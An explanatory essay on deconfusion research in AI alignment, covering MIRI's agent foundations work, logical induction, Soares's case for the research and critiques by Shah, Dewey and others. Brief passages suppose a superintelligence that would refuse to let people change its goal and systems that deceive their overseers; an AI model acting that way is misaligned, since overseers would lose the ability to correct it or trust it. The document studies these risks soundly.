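# The theory of impact of deconfusion research in AI alignment

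## What deconfusion is and where the idea came from

Deconfusion research aims to replace muddled concepts with ones that people can reason with. The researchers who use the word work mostly on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, even once the systems are more capable than their makers. Alignment researchers fear that a powerful system could end up with goals nobody chose and pursue them at humanity's expense. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins by acknowledging that even the standard for success "can be quite hazy".

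The word "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's first research agenda, from 2014, was titled "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". People still use the name "agent foundations" for mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, reasoning and goals are.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what is unclear about agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Existing theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei fairly well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot model all of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she can alter herself or break.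 Any real robot is in Emmy's position, but no theory describes her nearly as well as existing theories describe Alexei.

Even a simple choice can cause problems for an agent that reasons about itself. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The usual method is to calculate the expected payoff given each action, which requires dividing by the probability of that action. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $10, it gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, and the calculation for that action becomes zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a simple program that chooses by searching for proofs about its own behavior. With enough search time, it always takes the $5 because it finds a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the program does take the $5, which makes the statement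 "it takes the $10" false, and in logic a false statement implies anything.

Demski and Garrabrant read the puzzle, in which an agent takes $5 when it could take $10, as a sign that researchers have the wrong basic concept of choice for agents inside the world they act on. They do not expect real systems to make this particular mistake. They compare their work to science, and most other alignment research to engineering.

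### Soares's definition

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, named this kind of work "deconfusion" in a November 2018 research update, which several MIRI staff wrote together under his byline. He described it as something like making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. He argued that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of twenty he could think about infinity without such trouble. He didn't have the ability of Georg Cantor, the nineteenth-century mathematician who did much to clarify the subject, but he could learn what Cantor had worked out. Cantor's theory compares infinite collections by pairing off their members. An endless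 list with eight items added still pairs off with the original list, so 8 plus infinity is still infinity. Subtracting one infinite quantity from another has no fixed answer, so infinity can't be subtracted from both sides. Very able people can stay confused about a subject for generations, but once somebody resolves the confusion, an ordinary student can learn the result.

Soares thought that he and others who discuss advanced AI still resembled the mathematicians of 1700. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board, which is one reason not to worry that they will take over the world. Some of the dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is unclear what that means. It cannot require a correct picture of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well while believing in a forest full of spirits. It may require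 an internal model of reality, but then it is unclear why the spirit-filled forest counts as one and the chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused. He also admitted that he had to take care to avoid talking nonsense when he explained "optimization". The hope was that clearing up such ideas would help future developers see the alignment problem clearly.

### The rocket analogy

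To illustrate the point, Soares referred readers to a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had published the month before. It is set in a world with airplanes but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso, a skeptic, assumes that a craft will reach the Moon if the pilot points its nose at the Moon and corrects course along the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, a stand-in for MIRI, expects the craft to miss. She can't say which path would work, because nobody in her world knows how to describe a realistic trajectory mathematically.

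So Beth studies a toy problem. She asks at what speed and angle an ideal cannon must fire a ball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, for the ball to circle the planet forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, and says he is assuming too direct a link between her mathematics and rocket design. She argues that anyone who knew how to land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so her colleagues' failure to solve it is alarming in itself.

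The analogy explains why a research group might spend years on problems that look remote from its goal. It isn't evidence that alignment still needs a basic theory comparable to Newton's, so readers need other grounds for believing that. Theory was also only part of what the real Moon landing required. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Newtonian mechanics was useful for the trip but points to many other problems, many of them at least as hard.

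### Logical induction

Another of Beth's problems, "logical undiscreteness", is recognizably calculus. The name plays on logical uncertainty, a real problem that MIRI worked on. MIRI's 2016 answer to it became the standard example of deconfusion.

Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about coin tosses, but not about the logical consequences of what one already knows. For example, before calculating the 87,653rd digit of π, it seems reasonable to give a 10 percent probability that it is a 7, since there are ten digits and no obvious reason to favor one. But probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then 1+1=2 implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true while the second is false. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. *Logical Induction*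 (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces awareness of this problem back at least to 1950.

Their proposal treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 50 percent must buy and sell its shares at 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process produces proofs, much as a community of mathematicians does. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited gains at these prices while keeping its possible losses within a fixed bound. A strategy is efficiently computable if its daily computing time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. That exact cutoff is not crucial, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a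 shorter presentation of the theory.

Suppose a reasoner prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader risks losing about $50 before then. From then on, every share pays $1, so each new purchase brings a certain profit of 50 cents. The reasoner fails because the trader's possible loss is bounded while the winnings grow without limit.

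A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose mathematicians prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved alone. If the shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader who buys ten of each spends $5 and holds shares worth at least $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can always meet the criterion. One obstacle was self-reference, as in a sentence that amounts to "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders get rich by buying, while at any higher price, or at 50 cents exactly, it is false and they get rich by selling. They solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that a trader who buys when the price is low and sells when it is high must do neither at some price in between. As the days pass,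 the procedure combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader has no reason to trade.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that various writers had wanted from a good reasoner about mathematics. They designed their procedure to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each one about a 10 percent chance of being a 7. It also learns which sources to trust. In MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), Soares imagined a mathematician as gifted as Srinivasa Ramanujan producing a stream of conjectures that are hard to prove but always turn out to be true. A logical inductor starts giving them high probabilities well before it has the resources to check them. By Soares's account, MIRI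 already had simple methods for spotting patterns in what is provable and for spotting statistical patterns, and was surprised to find the two incompatible. Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both at once.

The result is not a usable program, and its authors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The procedure wastes computing power and has no method for selecting which questions are worth working on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

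Soares wrote in MIRI's 2018 update that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He was excited because MIRI could now write down a theory of how, even in principle, to assign reasonable-seeming probabilities to mathematical facts, which it could not do a few years earlier. He regarded the logical induction paper as a product of that change, and thought MIRI was only "a little less confused than we were before".

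Soares co-authored the paper, so he is judging his own work, and he somewhat undersells what came earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a 2012 method by Abram Demski was also computable and reached consistent beliefs in the limit. The advance was a reasoner whose beliefs become sensible early, before the proofs are available. Soares did understand why outsiders might be unimpressed, since a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it. He knew of no AI venue that would accept a paper whose main result was resolving its authors' confusion.

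### Shimi's redefinition

Soares defines deconfusion by its effect and does not specify how to achieve it. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) proposed a fuller account in which deconfusion dissolves confusion by reducing the object of thought to better understood ideas, "with an application in mind".

"Application" is the controversial word, and Shimi uses it very loosely, to include both curiosity and a gap in someone's plan for aligning AI. The purpose determines which version of a concept to look for and how exact it has to be, so there is no search for the concept's essence. For example, a definition in plain but well-understood terms may be enough to clarify an argument about AI risk but still be far too loose to program into a computer.

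Shimi also describes what confusion looks like from the inside: people contradict themselves, shift between meanings of a word without noticing, or argue for hours without finding where they disagree. Shimi counters this with three conceptual tools.

Deconfusion produces a handle, which is an explanation of the confusing concept in clearer terms that people can use directly. A handle may be a formula, a verbal definition, a list of examples or even a story. Shimi's examples include Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking, which Turner stated for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Shimi warns that it is easy to write down a formal definition but hard to argue that it captures the idea and that no other definition would capture it equally well.

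When researchers repeatedly lack the clearer terms they need, they have to build a language in which to state their handles. Shimi's less obvious example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. It divided the alignment problem in a new way, into whether developers train a system on the right objective and whether the trained system pursues that objective. Shimi's rule of thumb is that a handle serves the application directly, while a language first has to help clarify something else.

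A translation links the confusing subject to a field where people already think clearly, so researchers don't have to build a new language. Shimi knew of no example from alignment and gave one from computer science, Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which connected electronic circuits with Boolean logic.

Shimi distinguishes deconfusion from two activities that people had often equated it with. Because the word came from MIRI, many took it to mean fundamental research on agency and rationality. Shimi argued that deconfusion can serve any purpose, so people in prosaic alignment, who work on systems that use today's machine learning methods, can do it too. Shimi also credits the chef of a cooking class with deconfusing what different techniques do to food. Others equated deconfusion with distillation, the clear exposition of known results. A student who has not yet read a perfect textbook lacks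 understanding that already exists, whereas deconfusion in Shimi's sense is for cases where the understanding does not exist yet, although a new explanation occasionally improves on the idea it explains.

When the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether any good alignment research fell outside Shimi's account of deconfusion, Shimi named proposed solutions to alignment, most of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), and work that applies an already defined concept. Even Turner's power-seeking research stops being deconfusion once Turner starts using the definition of power-seeking. Shimi wrote that the account had not yet proved useful enough to count as a definition.

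The word has since spread beyond MIRI. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, last edited in May 2026, gives it both a narrow sense, the branch of alignment research described in the 2018 update, and a broad sense that applies to any domain. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's aim was research, not persuasion, but in September 2025 he and Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known figures, published a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*).

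## How clearer concepts are supposed to make AI safer

In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares argues for deconfusion in a chain of five steps. Developers of powerful AI will have to aim it precisely, and today's concepts are too muddled for that. Clearer concepts would let researchers state the alignment problem exactly. Someone could then condense the results into a form that others can learn, and AI developers would use them. Each step rests on its own assumptions.

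### Soares's chain

The first step starts from the expectation that smarter-than-human AI will apply "enormous forces of optimization" to real problems. Optimization here loosely means searching for actions that push events toward a particular outcome. Soares argued that the stronger these forces are, the more precisely researchers must direct them.

Soares explained what aiming involves in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition...”* (2023). He expects that the first artificial minds will by default be tangles of makeshift parts with no separate goal, and that what they finally do will depend on how they resolve the tensions among those parts. Some readers had thought he was describing an AI with a slot for its goal, where the hard part is getting the right goal into the slot. Soares thinks that building anything like a goal slot, and keeping it stable while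 the system reflects on itself, would take a mastery of cognition that developers are very unlikely to reach by default. He also expects a superintelligence to settle on one goal eventually, but by then it would not let people change that goal. The post clarifies his view and does not argue for it, so the first step still depends on the assumption that ordinary training won't aim powerful systems well enough.

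Soares supports the second step partly by citing his own trouble explaining "optimization" and "aiming". He adds that intelligence can be created without clear concepts. Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced human brains, which pursue goals that only correlated with passing on genes. For example, people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the network's score. Soares fears that this could also produce a capable system with goals its makers did not intend. However, evolution is a single case, and no one inspected its results along the way, as developers can when training a network.

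One researcher's confusion is also weak evidence about everyone else's. *We are confused about agency*, a forum essay by an agent foundations researcher, argues that statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already supply most of the necessary concepts. It puts the probability that "confusion" is the wrong description at about 65 percent. Agency may be more like biological life, with some shared principles and many mechanisms. In that case, researchers should work on narrower puzzles that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. A commenter replied that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time in much the same way. The author answered that there is no reason to assume that reasoning with limited resources has an elegant theory waiting to be found.

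The third step is to name the problem. Soares gives the example of conversations about AI risk in 1998, when even serious thinkers said that "we could just unplug it" or that the economy was already superintelligent, remarks that now sound confused. Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Soares believes that machine learning scientists began to take the danger seriously only after the main people warning about it had clarified their own ideas. But machine learning also improved greatly in those years, which may explain much of the change. The example is also about understanding a warning, while the chain requires concepts exact enough to help someone build a safe system.

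Soares expected this work to be serial, meaning that researchers cannot resolve some confusions until they have resolved others. If he is right, a large effort started late cannot make up for lost time, because most of the new researchers would be waiting for the same unfinished result.

The fourth step is condensation. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the intuition in what Soares counts as three lines of mathematics. Soares also mentions Archimedes, who could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before it became a simple formal subject. But a field could not build on Archimedes' intuitions until others could learn them accurately. Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's journal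 "at best". Most of his colleagues did not expect solutions to alignment to be nearly as compact as Maxwell's equations.

In the last step, AI developers learn the theory and use it. This assumes that they want to and that it fits what they are building. The second assumption was hard to meet in MIRI's view, because it thought an advanced system built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to align. Some of its new research therefore looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would be just as widely applicable but easier to understand and direct. If alignment required such an alternative, developers would have to change their basic methods as well as learn new ideas.

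A theory can influence engineers without telling them exactly what to build. *How theory can help AI safety*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes several ways this can happen. Einstein's equation E = mc² showed that people could in principle extract enormous energy from matter, which was a reason to keep studying radioactivity. Chaos theory, combined with observations of the weather, gives forecasters good reason not to attempt a detailed forecast a month ahead. Dovetail mostly expects qualitative results, for example that the probability of some outcome shrinks exponentially. Such results can guide a decision before anyone has worked out the exact number. But Dovetail is betting, as it says in *Our research agenda*, that its mathematical conclusions will apply in practice to the AI systems society builds.

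All five steps also have a deadline. Soares wanted the understanding to reach developers before they built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A 2025 forum post, *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that the work can be valuable even if humans cannot finish it in time. AI systems could take over the unfinished research, and people who had already clarified its main questions could direct them better.

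One commenter estimated that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because researchers could spend the same hours on existing systems or policy. Another pointed out that AI companies' leaders would have to want their AI agents to do it, though a third replied that outsiders could use publicly available models. A more basic problem is that people would have to trust the AI to do alignment research properly before that research had shown them how to make AI trustworthy. Partial progress would help most if it let people check the AI's work.

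### Interval arithmetic or probability theory

If deconfusion succeeds, the same insights might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain when this would happen.

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so calculations can contain small errors. A program asked for the square root of 2 normally returns one approximate number, such as 1.414. In interval arithmetic, the program takes a lower and an upper bound on the input and returns bounds on the answer. For example, if a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root lies between 1.37 and 1.45. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed, but it doesn't make the calculation faster. Insights like this would make alignment possible without opening new routes to AGI, and MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

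Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms. The theory alone isn't enough to build a system that recognizes cats in photographs, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. A theory of how to aim optimization might likewise start new lines of research into making AI more capable. If so, it is much less clear that publishing it would do good.

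MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, since the consequences of an idea may take five or ten years to appear. Partly for this reason, it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default" in 2018, meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

The worry about capabilities matters most if AGI is still far off. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect capabilities research. Most of the benefit would then come from applying the work directly to deep learning systems, which were not MIRI's main focus. Short timelines would weaken the case for secrecy, but also much of the case for seeking new foundations. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI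 was near.

Secrecy could also help researchers think more freely. They reported shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and finding it easier to think at closed retreats. Secrecy would save them time explaining half-formed ideas that outsiders could not use, much as most scientists could skip Faraday's journal and wait for Maxwell's work.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and raise money, because candidates and donors could see little of its work, and it would get less feedback from other scientists. He still expected faster progress overall. But secrecy postpones the last step in the chain, since developers can't use results they haven't seen. Soares recognized that a late release would give others less time to build on the work, and that they might duplicate it in the meantime.

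### Shimi's shorter route

Adam Shimi's 2021 account implies a much shorter chain of steps from deconfusion to safer AI. Someone already has an approach to alignment that depends on an unclear concept, and clarifying the concept lets the work continue. No one has to complete a theory of agency first or replace gradient descent.

Two of Shimi's examples come from prosaic alignment. Some of Paul Christiano's proposals rely on "universality", which roughly requires an overseer to know everything that the AI it supervises knows. It is hard to say what that means for a large neural network. Evan Hubinger hoped that "myopia", roughly a lack of concern for long-term consequences, would prevent a system from deceiving people. In each case, a proposal needs the concept, so a better definition would have a definite use. Shimi argued that even people who expect AI to turn out aligned by default would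 benefit from clearer concepts, because it is unclear what they expect to happen.

This route avoids several of Soares's assumptions, but the result is only as useful as the approach it serves. If it is impossible to train an overseer to match a more capable system, even a perfect definition of universality won't make the proposal work, though it may help researchers discover the problem sooner. Shimi's route also gives no special priority to research on agency. Soares needs the stronger claim that some basic confusions must be resolved before any reliable solution is possible.

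### Four cases for the research

Supporters of MIRI's work have defended it in different ways. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) identified four cases for highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), a common name for agent foundations in this debate.

The most modest case for the research, incidental utility, is only that it does some good. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that studying decision theory helps people understand how AI could fail through flawed methods of making decisions. Dai did not claim that this was more valuable than other safety research, and had earlier stopped working on decision theory, partly out of concern that it might advance capabilities, the danger in Soares's probability theory scenario.

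According to the other three cases, HRAD is the most important kind of AI safety research, and aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without it. They differ in what the research has to produce.

Advocates of deconfusion argue that people need to become much less confused about agency but do not need an exact theory of it. Rice and Manheim attribute this view to several people at MIRI, including Soares, Yudkowsky, Demski and Rob Bensinger. Demski does not believe there is a "true rationality" to discover, but thinks safety work looks fairly hopeless while people remain so confused about the things they call rationality. Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are unsolved, and from the simpler features of any solution.

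The precise specification case requires a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. The builders would understand how the agent reasons and could choose the safest design. Demski expects this to be possible at some point, though it is not necessarily his own goal.

The prediction case requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, including one that developers have trained without understanding it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for this, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth is working toward it. He compares the theory to statistical mechanics, which describes the collective behavior of huge numbers of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

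Rice and Manheim use logic to distinguish the last two cases. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how an AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory for which P(x) is true for at least one x, while prediction requires a theory for which P(x) is true for every x. The first kind of theory is much easier to develop, but someone still has to persuade developers to build the system it describes. The second kind would apply to whatever they build.

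Prediction may be too ambitious a goal. Commenting on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, the 2020 post by Issa Rice that led to the paper, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed to Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice). It states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Kosoy concluded that a workable theory would need at least some constraints on the agent's design. The theorem does not rule out rough predictions about the limited range of systems that developers train, which may be all that Wentworth needs. Bensinger thought that the deconfusion and precise specification cases sounded approximately right, but that nobody would have a theory of arbitrary agents in the critical period when AGI is new.

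Kosoy preferred to classify theoretical work by the guarantee it could provide. The best result would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm with a proof, or at least strong evidence, that it meets the definition. The next best would be a proof that an impractical algorithm meets the definition, with informal reasons to think that a practical one is equally aligned. Failing that, researchers could rigorously model every way alignment might fail and argue less formally that their algorithm avoids those failures. Kosoy would use the best of these that was ready before competing AI projects became too dangerous to ignore.

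### Rice's formula

Rice's post also combined the three stronger cases into one logical formula:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

The letters stand for these claims:

- A: research on making machine learning systems safe is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- C: researchers can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: people can use that precise theory to help align AGI.
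- E: researchers can find a precise theory that predicts the behavior of arbitrary agents.

A is the claim that there is no promising alternative to HRAD, B is the deconfusion case, C and D together are the precise specification case, and E is the prediction case. If the whole formula is true, HRAD deserves top priority. If A is false, the formula is false regardless of the others. If A and B are both true, the formula is true regardless of C, D and E.

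In the worst case, people have to resolve all five claims. Suppose that A is true, B is false, C is true and D is false. An imprecise theory then doesn't help, and researchers can find a precise one but can't use it for alignment. In this case, the whole formula is true exactly when E is true, so two people who agree on the first four claims could still reach opposite conclusions about HRAD if they disagree about E.

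The formula places a condition on C but not on E. Finding a precise theory of rationality (C) counts only if people can also use it (D), while E counts on its own. Rice and Manheim acknowledge that someone could accept a theory of arbitrary agents and still doubt that it would be enough to help with alignment. Their later version of the formula also requires that AI safety matters, but leaves E unchanged.

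One commenter on the 2020 post objected that Rice starts each case with HRAD and asks whether it leads to aligned AI. The commenter proposed starting with what an aligned system needs and working backwards. Aligning AGI may take some research beyond what mainstream AI researchers will have finished by the time they create it. The commenter suggested looking for questions that people can already state and work on, and that are likely to belong to the smallest sufficient set of this further research. Among these, the commenter favored questions whose answers would help with the rest of that set and would not bring AGI closer.

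On this view, HRAD could be an overwhelming priority even if it produced only one of several things needed to build an aligned system. But someone has to guess what R2 contains, which is hard if Soares is right that people are still too confused to state the alignment problem precisely. R2 also changes as mainstream researchers do more safety work, so a question that belonged to it in 2020 may not belong to it now.

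## The objection that the path is too indirect

Researchers could become much less confused about agency without making the AI systems that people build any safer. Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made this objection in 2020, in online exchanges with Abram Demski and the AI researcher Daniel Filan. In a 2019 interview with the research project AI Impacts, Shah had expressed less faith than MIRI in crisp formalizations of intelligence and in proofs that an AI system is safe. He had more faith in AI researchers fixing problems as they come up.

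### Shah's argument

Shah started from the idea that people make complicated things by stacking layers of concepts, and that anyone working on one layer relies on the layer below to behave as described. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume they will get the sum. In C, the programmer also has to worry about overflow, which happens when a number is too big for its storage space. Neither programmer has to think about how the machine adds binary digits. Shah thinks this reliability matters even more in groups, because explaining the caveats of an unreliable layer to everyone else takes a lot of time and effort.

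Logic gates, the basic circuits of a computer, are so reliable that engineers have built many layers on top of them, up to search engines, even though nobody could explain how a search engine works in terms of logic gates alone. Historians' theories of why England industrialized when it did can't support similar layers. Shah thinks imprecise theories can still be useful for questions close to them. For example, it takes only one step from the theory of evolution to explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, since resistant bacteria survive and multiply.

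Shah's case against MIRI's research combines three claims:

- It is very hard to use relatively imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them.
- Real AGI systems are at least two levels above the theories that MIRI works on.
- MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise.

He held all of this "with weak confidence".

Some invented numbers show why the extra levels matter. Suppose the assumptions at each level hold 70 percent of the time, independently of the other levels. Then the assumptions hold at every level 49 percent of the time with two levels and 34 percent with three. If the assumptions at each level hold 99 percent of the time, they hold at all three levels 97 percent of the time.

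Filan objected that people build on imprecise theories all the time. Management theory is imprecise, but he recalled evidence that management advice makes companies in developing countries considerably more productive. The founders of the United States also drew on theories of how a state can protect liberty. Shah agreed that such theories were worth developing, but he counted the resulting companies and governments as only one level above the theories. He gave no general rule for counting levels, so his argument is hard to test against new examples.

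Filan also pointed out that there are levels both above and below logical induction. Someone might base a decision theory on logical induction and use that decision theory to explain how several agents can cooperate. At the lower levels, someone has to implement the logical inductor with a machine learning algorithm, which depends on numerical software, which depends on hardware. Filan thought most of these lower levels were unproblematic, apart from machine learning, which often lacks a good theory of its own.

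Shah replied that machine learning was the only one that worried him. As he understood the plan, MIRI would develop a theory, AI researchers would use it to change how they do machine learning, and the new methods would lead to safe AGI. Issa Rice called these steps "levels of indirection" in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, because they are not layers of abstraction. Shah thought the same principle applied to them. If MIRI planned to avoid machine learning altogether, he would ask when its theory would account for computational complexity, meaning how much computing a task requires.

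The principle is less convincing when applied to levels of indirection. An error in a logic gate can corrupt everything that runs on it, but if a theory gives machine learning researchers an idea, they can test the idea on their own systems, and it may work even if the theory was only roughly right. Testing is less reassuring for dangers that appear only in systems more capable than the ones tested, which concern MIRI most.

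### Few assumptions or known errors

Demski doubted that safety requires exact predictions. Computer security experts don't usually need an exact model of their attackers, and a defense that relies on one is less likely to be secure. They want an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions must be about the system that developers build. If that system is a level or more above an imprecise theory, it is hard even to state the right assumptions, and nearly impossible to be very confident in them.

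Demski's point still weakens the demand for precision, since a theory might help people find a short list of safe assumptions without predicting much else. He and Shah agreed that they differed on whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to support a hierarchy of abstractions. Shah guessed that there is not.

Filan replied that a theory with known error bounds can tolerate failures in the level below. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for some failures. Economists can have a good model of a market even if some people in it act irrationally, as long as their mistakes are uncorrelated. The invented percentages above leave this out, because they are based on the assumption that every failure is fatal.

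Shah agreed that error bounds would make a theory easier to build on. But he would be surprised if a mathematical theory of agents like Emmy, who are part of the world they reason about, had bounds tight enough to be useful. He compared such a theory with theories of generalization, which try to explain how well a trained network will do on data it has not seen. To his knowledge, those theories did not give tight bounds for the main successes of deep learning.

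David Manheim made a related point in a comment on Rice's post. Quantum theory predicts more exactly than Newtonian physics, and physicists can move between the two because they know how much precision they lose. Behavioral economists, who study how people depart from perfect rationality, can't say how wrong their models are, so they can't combine them into a model of a whole economy. Economists do better by assuming people are perfectly rational because, although the assumption is false, they can begin to measure its error.

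If Manheim is right, a crude theory of agency could be worth building on, provided its users know how crude it is. Logical induction does not yet meet this standard, because its long-run guarantees don't bound the size of a reasoner's errors on a given day.

### What counts as precise

Rice's post defines a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels of abstraction or indirection, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. By this definition, imprecise theories cannot support anything two levels above them. Shah's argument then depends on whether MIRI's theories will stay imprecise, which means that nobody will manage to build anything two levels above them. But that is what Shah was trying to show, so the argument becomes circular.

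Shah's own wording avoids the problem. He suggested that people can build on an abstraction only if it gives extremely precise and accurate predictions. Researchers can check a theory's predictions without knowing what anyone will build on it, so evidence could show his claim to be false. He supports it with a handful of examples, mostly from engineering.

Under Rice's definition, nobody can know whether a theory is precise until people have tried to build on it. The 2020 post gives economics as an example of an imprecise field, but Rice and Manheim later used part of economics to illustrate a precise theory. Economists tried to explain markets in terms of individual preferences, and then inflation and recessions in terms of markets. The theory counts as precise to the extent that they succeeded.

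On the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Rice is unsure what "precise" means here. Rice also considers adding a fourth claim to Shah's argument, that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it. This would be a serious objection even if MIRI found the precise theory that Shah doubts is possible.

### Dewey's objection to exact theories

Daniel Dewey raised a similar worry in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. His main examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. It uses Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones.

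Both theories are exact, but neither seemed applicable to real AI systems. Dewey had found no case in which a complete description of this kind helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. He thought if HRAD was likely to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should apply to existing systems. He acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough.

Practical systems could only approximate such a theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. The theory's concepts might also be the wrong ones. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but Dewey doubted that this description would help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

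Dewey gave about a 20 percent chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10 percent. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or earn human approval.

Dewey was also influenced by how few AI researchers supported HRAD. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. But he knew that a lack of supporters can be misleading. He was fairly sure MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He still wanted someone to fund a moderate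 amount of HRAD research, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. He preferred to compare MIRI's work to that of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian reasoning to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He expected a better general understanding of how AI systems reason to help with many failures at once, and he did not match each open problem to a particular failure that solving it would prevent.

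Dewey was looking for exact theories that people had applied to AI systems, while Soares also accepted theories that help people choose and justify their methods. The Bayesian example shows that a theory can be useful in this looser way. But Soares chose famous successes, which provide little evidence about how often theories of reasoning turn out to be useful.

### Ngo and rationality realism

In a 2018 essay, Richard Ngo questioned whether an exact theory of reasoning exists. He called it "realism about rationality" to think that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation, but biologists have no simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more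 like fitness, since it is messy in both humans and neural networks. He meant the essay mainly to explain this position, not to defend it fully.

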